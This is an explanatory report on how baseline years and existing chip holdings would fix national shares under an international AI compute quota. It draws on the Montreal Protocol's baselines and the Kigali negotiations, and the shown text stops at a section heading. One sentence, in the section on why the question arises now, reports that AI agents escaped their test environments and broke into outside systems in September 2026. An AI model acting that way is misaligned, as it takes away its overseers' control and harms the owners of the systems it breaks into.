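# Baseline years and existing holdings in proposals to share out AI compute

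## What a compute quota is and who holds the compute

A compute quota is a limit on how much AI computing power a state or company may hold or use. No agreement in force appears to set such quotas among states. The closest precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which limited each country to a percentage of what it had made and used in 1986. Countries that already made a lot therefore kept the right to make more than others. The same rule for AI would start from a very uneven distribution, because a handful of US companies own most of the world's AI chips.

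### Units of compute

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Each ChatGPT answer, for example, uses a little compute in a data centre. AI chips, such as the H100 from the US company Nvidia, do this work by carrying out many simple calculations at once. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one such calculation, for instance 2.5 times 3.1, and FLOP/s is the number a chip performs per second. One H100 has a rated peak of roughly 2,000 trillion low-precision operations per second. A person doing one multiplication every second would need more than 60 million years to do that many.

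AI chips differ so much in speed that counting them is a poor guide to capacity, so researchers convert the counts to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, does this in its *AI Chip Owners* dataset by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so one million of them make about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI describes the conversion as approximate and most accurate for training, and two fleets with the same rating can differ in memory and software.

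### Quotas, thresholds and export caps

A quota applies to everything one party holds or uses, and different parties can get different amounts, as when a fishing agreement gives Norway and Iceland different tonnages of cod. A threshold applies to a single training run or a single cluster of chips, and the number is the same for everyone. A company can stay below a threshold on every run and still own millions of chips. Under an export cap, a government restricts how many chips its companies may sell to a given buyer, as the United States does with China. The cap doesn't limit the supplier's own stock or the chips the buyer makes at home.

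Of these limits, only a quota depends directly on a baseline, meaning a measured past amount from which to calculate what each party may have. In its simplest form:

quota of a party = allowed percentage × what that party held in the baseline period

Suppose one party held 5 million H100-equivalents in the baseline period and another held 50,000. If the allowed percentage is 100, each keeps everything it held. At 60%, they keep 3 million and 30,000, and the ratio between them is still 100 to 1. Giving out quotas in proportion to past holdings is called grandfathering. Incumbents are parties with large baseline shares, and latecomers are parties with small shares who want larger ones. A party whose quota exceeds its current holdings has headroom to grow.

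Governments could also set quotas without a baseline, for instance by population or by auction. Thresholds and export caps don't need a baseline either. Past holdings affect how much such a limit hurts, but nobody has to measure them to set it.

### Who owns the chips

The most detailed ownership figures are for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five US hyperscalers, the companies that build data centres on the largest scale, own 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024. The five are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, and almost 4 million of those come from chips it designed itself. Meta owns about 10% of the world total. All Chinese companies together own just over 5%, less than any one of the top US hyperscalers.

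These are shares of about 20 million H100-equivalents sold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running at the end of 2025, assuming chips start running three months after delivery. Owners other than the hyperscalers and the Chinese companies hold nearly a quarter of the total, but some of them are also American, such as Elon Musk's xAI. The ownership data therefore don't show exactly how much compute is held outside the United States and China.

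The figures for who holds AI compute are estimates and do not come from any official register. Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from chipmakers' revenue and divides it among buyers using analysts' estimates, company statements and capital spending. For China, it adds up Nvidia's sales of chips designed for the Chinese market and assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers. The results are good enough to identify the large holders. A treaty that turned each percentage point into a legal right would need better numbers, and parties would have a reason to dispute every one of them.

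Owning compute is also different from using it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these median estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
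| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI used between 10% and 15% of the compute then in operation, and the five developers together probably used less than half. OpenAI would get almost nothing if the baseline were set by how much compute it owned, but it might get the largest share if the baseline were set by how much it used.

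### Where the chips are

In May 2025, about three-quarters of the performance of the world's chip clusters was in the United States and 15% was in China, according to Epoch AI, which leaves about a tenth for all other countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's dataset, also reports a shift from public to private ownership, with industry's share of the total rising from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

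Epoch AI estimated that its *GPU Clusters* dataset covered only 10–20% of world cluster performance in March 2025, but thought the overall distribution was broadly representative. It has since replaced the dataset with a database of data centres.

A newer estimate is available partly second-hand, through Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*. The newsletter reports that Epoch researchers used customs records and chip production data to estimate where new AI computing power went between 2022 and June 2026. About 72% went to the United States and less than 10% to China. The US share of each year's supply was 60–63% from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. The newsletter promotes American technology and is a poor source for exact figures, but the rising US share is consistent with the hyperscalers' growing share in Epoch's ownership data.

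*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the European Union's share of AI compute below 5%. By its count, all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to hold less computing power than one cluster that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known AI chip sites in operation. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, assumes a European share of about 5%, down from 6–7% in early 2025. With the May 2025 figures for the United States and China, that would leave roughly 5% for all other countries combined.

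### Why the published ratios run from 5 to 1 up to 16 to 1

Published figures for the American lead over China in compute conflict. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, gives five to one. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives nine to one, and 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast on AI risk, gives roughly sixteen to one. Heffernan (2026), in the market commentary *United States vs China*, attributes the figure of sixteen to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and describes it as an advantage in training compute, which is only part of a country's total compute.

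| Estimate | What it covers | US to China |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Advanced chips, 2024 (75% and 15%) | 5 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, clusters | Location, May 2025 (about 75% and 15%) | 5 to 1 |
| Banyan Hill, relaying Epoch | New supply by country, 2022 to June 2026 | over 7 to 1 |
| Parrack | AI compute, October 2026 | about 9 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, owners | Five US companies against all Chinese ones, end of 2025 | almost 14 to 1 (arithmetic) |
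| 80,000 Hours | AI computing power, 2026 | roughly 16 to 1 |

The estimates differ partly because they are for different dates. Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that world AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, chips that existed a year ago make up only about 30% of today's stock. An estimate for 2024 therefore covers a small part of what exists now, and if most of the new chips go to the United States, the ratio rises with each later count.

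Counting compute by owner rather than by location also raises the US share, because US hyperscalers often build data centres abroad. A chip that Microsoft runs in Malaysia counts as American by owner but Malaysian by location. Location seems the more natural basis for a limit on states, since a government can inspect and switch off data centres on its own territory. However, the data on ownership are better than the data on location.

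The largest uncertainty is how many chips Chinese companies use without appearing as their owners. Epoch's ownership figures leave out smuggled chips and foreign chips that Chinese companies rent. Epoch cites Grunewald and Fist's estimate that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips were smuggled in 2024, and thinks smuggling is unlikely to reach the millions needed to close much of the gap. Renting could matter far more. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, and its main conclusion is that nobody knows the true figure.

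ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count all chips bought, smuggled, made in China and rented abroad, and reached a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A companion piece, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, started from the workloads that Chinese AI has to serve and also arrived at 2.8 million. This agreement offers limited reassurance because the second estimate depends on assuming that 20% of China's chips are busy at any given moment. The analysis gives 10% to 30% as the plausible range, and those two values would produce totals of about 5.6 million and 1.9 million.

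Still, the figure shows how much the result can depend on what is counted. US cloud companies hold about 16 million H100-equivalents and Chinese companies own about 1 million, which gives the US a lead of 16 to 1, though the Institute for Progress may have reached its number another way. With ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million for China, the lead is less than 6 to 1. It would be smaller still if the chips that Chinese customers rent were subtracted from the US total.

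A country's share also depends on the unit used to measure compute. According to Europe 2031, China's share is about 5% in H100-equivalents but 11.5% in gigawatts of electrical power, because Chinese hardware needs more electricity for the same work. Measuring the baseline in gigawatts instead of H100-equivalents would therefore more than double China's quota. The number of chips gives another result: Epoch research cited by Banyan Hill puts China's share of the supply since 2022 at 18% by chip count, but less than 10% by computing power.

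### Why the question arises now

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter, as quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In September, after AI agents had escaped their test environments and broken into outside systems, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and Elon Musk made similar calls. Parrack takes pacing to mean running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute that companies spend on it. The AI Futures Project suggests that each company might have to devote at least 70% of its compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research that it publishes. Those percentages apply to the compute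 a company already has, so they need no baseline and move no compute between countries. An international cap on total holdings, however, would require someone to decide how much compute each country gets. The pacing proposals described here come from researchers and people inside AI companies. None is a government proposal for national shares of compute, though a government may have made one elsewhere.

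## How the ozone treaty used 1986 as its baseline

The ozone layer filters out much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. The Montreal Protocol limited chemicals that destroy ozone, most importantly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. CFCs are stable near the ground, but sunlight breaks them apart high in the atmosphere, and the chlorine they release destroys ozone. Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union, signed the treaty in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. They measured the limits against 1986, the last full year before they signed.

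### Production, consumption and the timetable

The original text, printed in the Official Journal of the European Communities' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1988), puts separate limits on production and consumption. Production is the amount a country makes minus the amount it destroys by approved methods. Consumption has a special meaning:

consumption = production + imports − exports

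Under the treaty, a country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 50 counts as consuming 70 tonnes, even if some of that is stored in a warehouse. *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer 2012* (2012), a short history by the UN Environment Programme, explains that this definition of consumption covers everything that stays in the country each year, so countries could build up stocks for later use.

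The limits on production and consumption matter to different countries. According to UNEP data, the United States made about 311,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1986 and consumed about 306,000. China made 11,500 tonnes and consumed 29,200, so more than half of its supply came from abroad.

The treaty measures chemicals in weighted tonnes. Each country multiplies the weight of each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential (ODP), the damage it does to the ozone layer compared with the same weight of CFC-11, and then adds up the results. A tonne of CFC-113 counts as 0.8 tonnes, and a tonne of halon-1301, a gas for putting out fires, counts as ten. The weighting puts different chemicals on a common scale, as H100-equivalents do for AI chips. CFCs and halons had separate limits, so a country could not make more of one by cutting the other.

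The 1987 timetable for CFCs was:

| Start of limit | Allowed percentage of 1986 level |
|---|---|
| July 1989 | 100% |
| July 1993 | 80% |
| July 1998 | 50% |

The treaty only froze halons at the 1986 level, starting in 1992. Each limit applied in the first 12-month period and "in each 12-month period thereafter", with no end date. The preamble named elimination as the ultimate objective, but the timetable stopped at a 50% cut. Each government chose how to meet its national limit, and the United States gave allowances to its chemical companies.

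Some of the 1986 figures were estimates. Countries had to report their data within three months of joining, or send their best estimates if they had no data. According to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Director of the United Nations Environment Programme* (1989), it sent its own estimates to countries that had reported nothing and treated those figures as correct unless the countries objected by 30 August 1988. The resulting world total was about 1.14 million unweighted tonnes of CFCs and halons. UNEP's *Report of the Secretariat on the Reporting of Data by the Parties* (1991) later put the total at 1.17 million, because real reports had replaced some of the estimates. By then the secretariat had sent six requests for data, and some parties still had not answered.

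A 3% error in the world total is small compared with the uncertainty about China's AI chips. CFCs were easier to count because few countries made them. Only 13 parties, including the EEC, reported any production for 1986.

### What equal percentages left each person

The table below applies the general rule to three countries. It uses UNEP's 1986 consumption figures and rounded 1986 populations of 240 million for the United States, 1.07 billion for China and 800 million for India.

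| Country | CFC consumption in 1986 (ODP tonnes) | Per person at 100% | At 80% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 305,964 | 1.27 kg | 1.02 kg | 0.64 kg |
| China | 29,237 | 27 g | 22 g | 14 g |
| India | 2,202 | 2.8 g | 2.2 g | 1.4 g |

An American's share is about 460 times an Indian's in every column, because a uniform percentage cut leaves the ratio between countries unchanged. India would have had to halve an amount already close to zero. But neither India nor China had joined when the limits began, and developing countries had less strict rules, so the table shows what the rule would have done without its exceptions.

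Developed countries accounted for 88% of CFC consumption and 95% of production in 1986. The United States had 29% of each. Compute is much more concentrated, with about three-quarters of cluster performance in the United States, so a baseline rule like the treaty's would lock in a wider gap between countries.

The 1987 text also tied voting power to consumption. If the parties couldn't reach consensus on further cuts, a two-thirds majority could decide, but the countries in that majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption. On the 1986 figures, the United States and the EEC together accounted for 55% of world consumption, so together they could have blocked any decision.

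### Exceptions for producers

Under Article 2(5), a country that had made less than 25,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1986 could transfer part of its production limit to another country, or receive part of another country's limit, as long as the two together stayed within their combined limit. Canada, with about 19,000 tonnes, and Australia, with about 15,000, both qualified. Either could have closed an inefficient plant and let the other replace the lost output.

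In 1990 the parties widened this clause. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) gives the new wording, which allowed any party to transfer any portion of its production limit to any other party. A country could now give away, or perhaps sell, a share that came from its 1986 production.

Article 2(6) dealt with factories that did not exist yet. A developed country could add the output of a new plant to its 1986 production if it met all of these conditions:

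- The plant was under construction or under contract before 16 September 1987, the day of the signing.
- National legislation had provided for it before 1 January 1987.
- The country finished it by 31 December 1990.
- The extra output did not raise the country's consumption above 0.5 kg per person a year.

Negotiators wrote the clause with the Soviet Union in mind, although no country is named in it. The Soviet five-year plan for 1986 to 1990 included new CFC plants, and the deadline in the clause is the last day of that plan. The Soviet entry in UNEP's 1991 report fits this account. The Soviet Union had reported figures for 1990, and the secretariat listed them as 1986 data while asking for clarification. The entry of about 122,000 tonnes of CFCs is roughly 0.43 kg per person, below the limit of 0.5 kg.

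This exception moved the baseline for one large party by up to four years without changing the year written in the treaty. Countries negotiating a treaty on compute would probably demand a similar exception, because companies sign contracts for data centres years before the chips start running.

The treaty also let producers exceed their limits, but only to meet the "basic domestic needs" of developing countries or to take over production from another party. They could go over by up to 10% of their 1986 production in the first two stages, and by up to 15% once the 50% limit applied. At that last stage, the United States could have made about 156,000 tonnes under the basic rule and another 47,000 tonnes under this clause, or 65% of its 1986 production in total. The clause gave developing countries a source of CFCs, but the right to make and sell the extra amount went to countries that already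 had factories.

### Article 5 and the limit of 0.3 kg per person

Article 5 was the main concession to latecomers. It let developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kg of the controlled chemicals per person a year delay each step of the timetable by ten years, so their freeze would begin in 1999 instead of 1989. During the delay their consumption could grow, but only up to 0.3 kg per person a year.

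Developing countries whose consumption was above 0.3 kg per person had to follow the rules for industrialised countries. India Environment Portal's *Drop in consumption level of CFCs, halons* reports that Bahrain, Malta, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates turned out to be above this limit. Singapore, with fewer than 3 million people, had consumed more than 4,400 tonnes of CFCs in 1986, more per person than the United States.

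The allowance of 0.3 kg per person was far more than large, poor countries used. India could have gone up to 240,000 tonnes a year, more than 100 times what it used in 1986, and China to 321,000 tonnes, more than the United States consumed. If both had reached the limit, their combined increase of about 530,000 tonnes would have more than offset the roughly 460,000 tonnes saved by a 50% cut in all developed countries.

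But the allowance was temporary. When the delay ended, a country's baseline would be its average consumption in 1995–97 or 0.3 kg per person, whichever was lower. India consumed 6,703 tonnes in 1997, or about 7 grams per person, so its actual use set its baseline. A country got a larger permanent share only if it had the money and factories to expand within those ten years. Article 5 therefore postponed basing shares on past consumption, but did not replace that method with equal shares per person.

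### Why India and China stayed out, and what they got in London

India and China did not sign the treaty in 1987. They argued that industrialised countries had caused nearly all of the damage, and that poorer countries would have to give up cheap refrigeration just as their people were beginning to afford it. They wanted money to pay for switching to substitutes, and access to the technology for making them, much of which Western chemical companies owned. The same argument appears in UNEP's *Final Report* on a working-group session before the London meeting, which refers to countries whose "contribution to the problem had been negligible". China and India attended that session as non-parties.

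The data support the claim about responsibility. In 1986, India accounted for 0.2% of world CFC consumption and China for just under 3%. Both countries also had bargaining power, because a country outside the treaty had no limit on its consumption, not even the Article 5 limit of 0.3 kg per person.

Countries that stayed out of the treaty also faced trade restrictions. Parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty taking effect. From 1993, a party could no longer subtract exports to non-parties from its own consumption, so those exports would count against its quota. The treaty also provided for a later ban on products containing CFCs, which could have shut out Indian or Chinese refrigerators.

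In London in June 1990, the parties amended the treaty, which answered many of the objections. They created the Multilateral Fund, into which developed countries pay so that developing countries can cover the extra cost of switching. It started with $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. A new article required each party to take practicable steps to transfer substitute technologies "under fair and most favourable conditions". A paragraph added to Article 5 said that developing countries' ability to meet their obligations would depend on receiving this money and technology.

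The parties also dropped the voting rule based on consumption. Under the new rule, a decision without consensus needed two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of developing countries and a majority of developed ones. UNEP explains that the old rule had "placed undue power in the hands of the largest users". By 2012 the parties had never used either rule, because they had reached every decision by consensus.

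China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. *The road ahead*, an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, calls the fund "pivotal in securing ratification by the developing nations". The timing supports this, but several things changed at once in London and the trade restrictions were about to tighten, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect was due to the fund. About ten years after the signing, the fund had allocated $570 million to projects in more than 100 countries. China had received the most, followed by India with around $40 million. By 2012 the fund had supported more than 6,000 projects worth over $2.5 billion.

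The 1986 baseline stayed in place, so the United States and Europe kept their large starting shares. India and China still joined, on terms that gave them more time to comply, a later baseline and financial help.

### How later baselines moved

The parties added more chemicals over time and chose new baselines for them. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) were the first substitutes for CFCs, and they damage the ozone layer less. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which came next, don't destroy ozone, but many are strong greenhouse gases. In October 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda, the parties agreed to limit them.

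| Chemicals | Countries | Baseline | Final limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Developed | 1986 | Zero from 1996 |
| CFCs | Developing | 1995–97 average, or 0.3 kg per person if lower | Zero from 2010 |
| HCFCs | Developed | 1989, plus 2.8% of 1989 CFC consumption | Zero from 2030 |
| HCFCs | Developing | 2009–10 average | Zero from 2030, with small amounts for repairs until 2040 |
| HFCs | Most developed | 2011–13 average, plus 15% of HCFC baseline | 15% of baseline from 2036 |
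| HFCs | Most developing, including China | 2020–22 average, plus 65% of HCFC baseline | 20% of baseline from 2045 |
| HFCs | India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states | 2024–26 average, plus 65% of HCFC baseline | 15% of baseline from 2047 |

Developing countries got a later baseline than developed countries each time. The parties chose the years in advance, so governments and companies knew which years would count. The 1987 text already specified 1995–97. For HCFCs, the parties first chose 2015, then in 2007 replaced it with the average of 2009 and 2010.

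With a future baseline, a country can increase its share by producing more before the baseline years are over. Under the CFC rules, developing countries almost doubled their CFC production between 1986 and 1997, from 56,000 to 110,000 tonnes. India's grew almost elevenfold and China's more than fourfold. By then, the parties had extended the 1995–97 baseline to developing countries' production quotas as well as their consumption quotas, as *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records.

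The figures do not prove that anyone expanded to get a larger quota. Consumption in developing countries rose by only 7% over the same period, so much of the new production probably replaced imports from developed countries, which had cut production by 95%. Rising incomes would have increased demand in India and China in any case.

The HCFC baseline for developed countries contains another kind of grandfathering. A country's limit depended on its past use of both HCFCs and CFCs, since companies needed HCFCs to replace CFCs. The United States had an HCFC baseline of about 15,300 tonnes. If its CFC consumption in 1989 was close to the 1986 level, more than half of that baseline came from its CFC use. Heavy users of CFCs thus received higher HCFC limits, and under the Kigali rules the HCFC baselines then raised the HFC baselines.

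### The bargaining over baseline years in 2016

By 2016 governments had almost 30 years of experience with baselines and knew how the choice of year would affect them. UNEP's *Updated consolidation of the amendment proposals submitted by parties* (2016) sets out four competing drafts for limiting HFCs. One came from Canada, Mexico and the United States, another from the European Union and its members, a third from eight island states including Kiribati and the Philippines, and the fourth from India.

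At a meeting in Vienna in July 2016, negotiators compiled a table of the baseline years, consumption freeze dates and first cuts that each country or group proposed. For developing countries, the requested baselines ranged from 2017–19, which African and Pacific island countries supported, to 2028–30, which India wanted.

The eleven years between those two requests could make a large difference to a country's quotas. If its HFC use grew by 10% a year, its average for 2028–30 would be almost three times its average for 2017–19, and every quota calculated from that average would grow in proportion. Countries with fast-growing markets for air conditioning therefore had a strong reason to ask for late years. Small island states had little industry to protect and much to lose from a warmer climate.

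The same negotiation also covered money. India's draft defined "full conversion costs" to include patents, research and the profits a factory would lose by closing, as well as new equipment. A country that expected less compensation had more reason to insist on a late baseline, because it would need room to keep using HFCs for longer.

In Kigali the parties agreed to split developing countries into two groups. Most of them, including China, accepted a baseline of 2020–22. India and nine others got 2024–26, four years earlier than India had asked for.

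### From a permanent limit to a phase-out

The 1987 timetable would have made unequal shares permanent. After the 50% cut, an American would have kept the right to 0.64 kg a year indefinitely. The London meeting also replaced this timetable. According to UNEP, the new one required developed countries to cut CFCs by 50% by 1995 and 85% by 1997, and to end them by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992, the parties moved the end date to 1996, with exceptions for essential uses.

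A phase-out works on the gap between two countries in a simple way. If p is the allowed percentage, then

gap in quotas = p × (baseline of country A − baseline of country B)

The ratio between the quotas is the same at every value of p above zero, but the gap shrinks along with p. The gap between the United States and India was about 304,000 tonnes at 100%, and would have been 152,000 at 50% and nothing at zero. Under this timetable, an incumbent's larger share was a temporary allowance for the few years before the chemicals were phased out.

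Because developing countries had later deadlines, the ranking of countries by CFC consumption reversed for a while. In 1997 the United States consumed 917 tonnes of CFCs, India 6,703 and China 51,076. For more than a decade, only the countries that had started with the smallest shares were still allowed to use CFCs for ordinary purposes.

Substitutes made the phase-out possible, because people wanted cold food and working fire extinguishers and didn't care which gas was inside. In 1987 negotiators considered halons so essential that they could agree only on a freeze. Five years later they agreed to end halon production and consumption in developed countries by 1994. The phase-out removed the unequal quotas but not every inequality, since companies in rich countries had earned money from CFCs for decades and often owned the substitutes too.

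The Kigali rules are different because they never cut the limits to zero. Developed countries can keep using 15% of their HFC baseline, and developing countries 15% or 20% of theirs, with no end date so far. Old differences in consumption therefore remain in the quotas indefinitely. This may be one reason the parties argued so hard in 2016 about baseline years, although the cost and timing of the cuts also mattered.

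A compute quota would resemble the Kigali rules or the original 1987 timetable more than the CFC phase-out. None of the 2026 pacing proposals aims to eliminate AI chips, so unequal quotas based on past holdings would last as long as the treaty did.

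## How a baseline year would fix national shares of compute

A treaty that capped the world's compute could divide the cap by past holdings with one formula:

quota of a party = total cap × (that party's baseline holding ÷ all parties' baseline holdings)

The ozone treaty instead gave each country a percentage of its own 1986 amount and set no world total in advance. This produces the same quotas as dividing up a fixed world cap, if the cap equals that percentage of the world baseline. The two methods differ when a country revises its baseline. If Canada had found another 1,000 tonnes of CFCs in its 1986 records, no other country's quota would have changed. Under a fixed world cap, any addition to one party's baseline reduces every other party's quota, so each party has a reason to check the others' numbers.

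### A worked example

In an invented world with 100 units of compute, A is the large incumbent, B is its main rival, C is a small latecomer, and R is all the remaining countries together.

| Party | Baseline holding | Quota if the cap is 50 | Quota if the cap is 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 37.5 | 150 |
| B | 12 | 6 | 24 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| R | 12 | 6 | 24 |

A cap of 50 would halve every country's compute. A would still have 6.25 times as much as B, but the gap between them would fall from 63 units to 31.5. A treaty meant to slow growth rather than shrink the stock might set the cap at 200, which would keep the same ratio but double the original gap to 126 units.

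The ratio matters most for who can train the better model, because developers tend to get a similar improvement each time they multiply their training compute by the same factor. Heffernan relays an estimate by the Institute for Progress that a 16-to-1 advantage in training compute would give a lead of about 13 months, if Chinese companies could not learn from the outputs of US models. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling would add about three months, and A's 6.25-to-1 advantage would give it a lead of eight or nine months. These estimates assume that compute keeps growing. Under a fixed cap, B would never reach A's current amount of compute, so A's lead might last longer.

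The gap matters more for how much work each side's AI systems can do. If one unit can run a million AI agents, A can run 63 million more than B before the cap and 31.5 million more after it. A government that fears being outnumbered in a cyberattack would consider the smaller gap an improvement. Neither measure helps C much, because it needs to know whether half a unit is enough for its hospitals, universities and companies.

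### The baseline year

Suppose the parties wait a few years before measuring, and by then the world's stock has doubled to 200 units and B holds 40. B's share has risen from 12% to 20%, so its quota under the same cap of 50 units is 10 instead of 6. The other parties lose those 4 units. If B had only doubled its holdings to 24, its quota would still be 6, because a later year helps only those who grow faster than the world.

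For the United States and China, the best year depends on export controls and on how fast China can make its own chips. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026 by the research firm Rhodium Group, works through two scenarios. In one, President Trump makes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent US compute through American hyperscalers. In the other, the United States strictly enforces its controls, stops smuggling and withdraws licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China. The last column of the table below converts Rhodium's ratios into China's share of a 100-unit cap split between only the two countries.

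| Scenario | Year | US to China | China's quota out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with China | 2027 | 7 to 1 | 12.5 |
| Deals, weak growth in Chinese chipmaking | 2030 | 5 to 1 | 16.7 |
| Deals, strong growth in Chinese chipmaking | 2030 | 3 to 1 | 25.0 |
| Strict controls | 2027 | 12 to 1 | 7.7 |
| Strict controls, weak growth in Chinese chipmaking | 2030 | 17 to 1 | 5.6 |
| Strict controls, strong growth in Chinese chipmaking | 2030 | 5 to 1 | 16.7 |

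China would prefer a 2030 baseline to a 2027 one in three of the four cases, and the United States would prefer 2027. In the fourth case, where the controls are strict and Chinese chipmaking grows slowly, the preferences reverse. Negotiators would have to choose the year without knowing which case they were in, and a 2030 baseline could give China from 5.6 to 25 units. Rhodium considers a muddled path between the two scenarios most likely.

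The United States could also influence the result after agreeing on a year. Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement of US controls would raise the 2027 ratio from 6 to 12, which would cut China's quota from 14.3 units to 7.7. The United States could relax the controls in 2028, but China's lower baseline would stay in the treaty. China would therefore have good reason to reject any baseline year in which the controls were in force, or to ask for an adjustment.

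Other countries would also benefit from particular baseline years. Europe 2031 projects that Europe's share of the world's AI power capacity will rise from 5% to 8% in 2028, then fall to slightly above 5% in 2031. Under a cap of 50 units, a 2028 baseline would give Europe 4 units and a 2031 baseline slightly more than 2.5.

### Location, owner or user

Rhodium's ratios compare compute installed in the United States with compute available to Chinese companies anywhere. A chip in Virginia that ByteDance rents could therefore count toward both totals. A treaty would need one rule for assigning each chip to a country.

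Imagine that R's 12 units include a data centre in the Gulf with 2 units. An American company owns it, and a company from B rents all of it. The quotas under a cap of 50 would be:

| Chips count for the country of | A | B | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 37.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Owner | 38.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 5 |
| User | 37.5 | 7 | 0.5 | 5 |

Three governments could each claim the same data centre. The Gulf state supplies the land and electricity, the American company paid for the chips, and the company from B does all the computing. Real projects in the region could be large enough to cause such a dispute. Europe 2031 lists 5 gigawatts of announced projects in the United Arab Emirates, equal to about a sixth of the world's AI data centre capacity at the start of 2026.

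The choice would make an even bigger difference to China. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that chips rented abroad made up about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026, while its *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, from about a week earlier, gives two-fifths. A count by location or by owner would leave those chips out of China's baseline. Miller, in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, mentions a reported $1.2 billion contract between Tencent and a data centre in Japan, whose chips would count toward Japan's baseline if chips were counted by location.

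A recent US regulation uses all three tests at once. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, began to require licences for chips that go to certain data centres abroad. As ChinaTalk explains, the rule depends on these facts:

- Location: it covers data centres outside the United States but not, for now, those inside.
- User: it applies if companies with a Chinese parent get access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s.
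- Owner: chips for five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, need a licence, but buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments monthly.

Because the rule doesn't apply inside the United States, Chinese companies might move their rented computing from Malaysia to Virginia. A baseline by location would then count that computing toward the United States instead of Malaysia, even though the same companies were doing the same work. A baseline by user would avoid this, but it would need records that only cloud companies have. One chip can serve customers from several countries in an afternoon, so officials would have to average its use over months.

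### Chips on order or under construction

A data centre takes years to build, so on any baseline date a large amount of compute will be contracted for or under construction but not yet running. The ozone negotiators faced this problem with the Soviet Union's unfinished CFC plants and added a clause to cover such plants.

Counting everyone's orders helps parties whose orders are large compared with what they already have. Suppose C holds 1 unit and has ordered 3 more, while A, B and R have each ordered as much as they hold. The baseline total is then 202 units, of which C has 4, and C's quota rises from 0.5 to almost 1. If C had ordered only 1 unit, its quota would stay at 0.5.

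Europe might benefit in the same way. Europe 2031 forecasts that the continent will have about 2 gigawatts of AI data centres at the end of 2026 and almost 21 by 2031, based on known and announced projects, but it says some of these may never be built. If announced projects counted towards baselines, governments could easily announce data centres just to raise theirs.

Signed contracts are better evidence, although they can also fall through. According to ChinaTalk, Tencent was reportedly going to rent 100,000 chips from Oracle for five years, but Oracle called off the deal in early November 2026 after US officials objected. A treaty that counted contracts by user would have credited those chips to China in October but not in December.

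A blocked purchase is harder to classify. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, about as much compute as China's entire rented supply. BIS returned the applications without a decision. China could argue that these chips belong in its baseline because its companies were ready to buy them, and the United States could answer that no sale took place.

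Chinese companies may lose access even to chips they already use. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that some overseas data centres already serving these companies need US permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. If BIS refuses many of them, a baseline that counts chips by user could be much smaller for China in March 2027 than in January.

### Replacing old chips with faster ones

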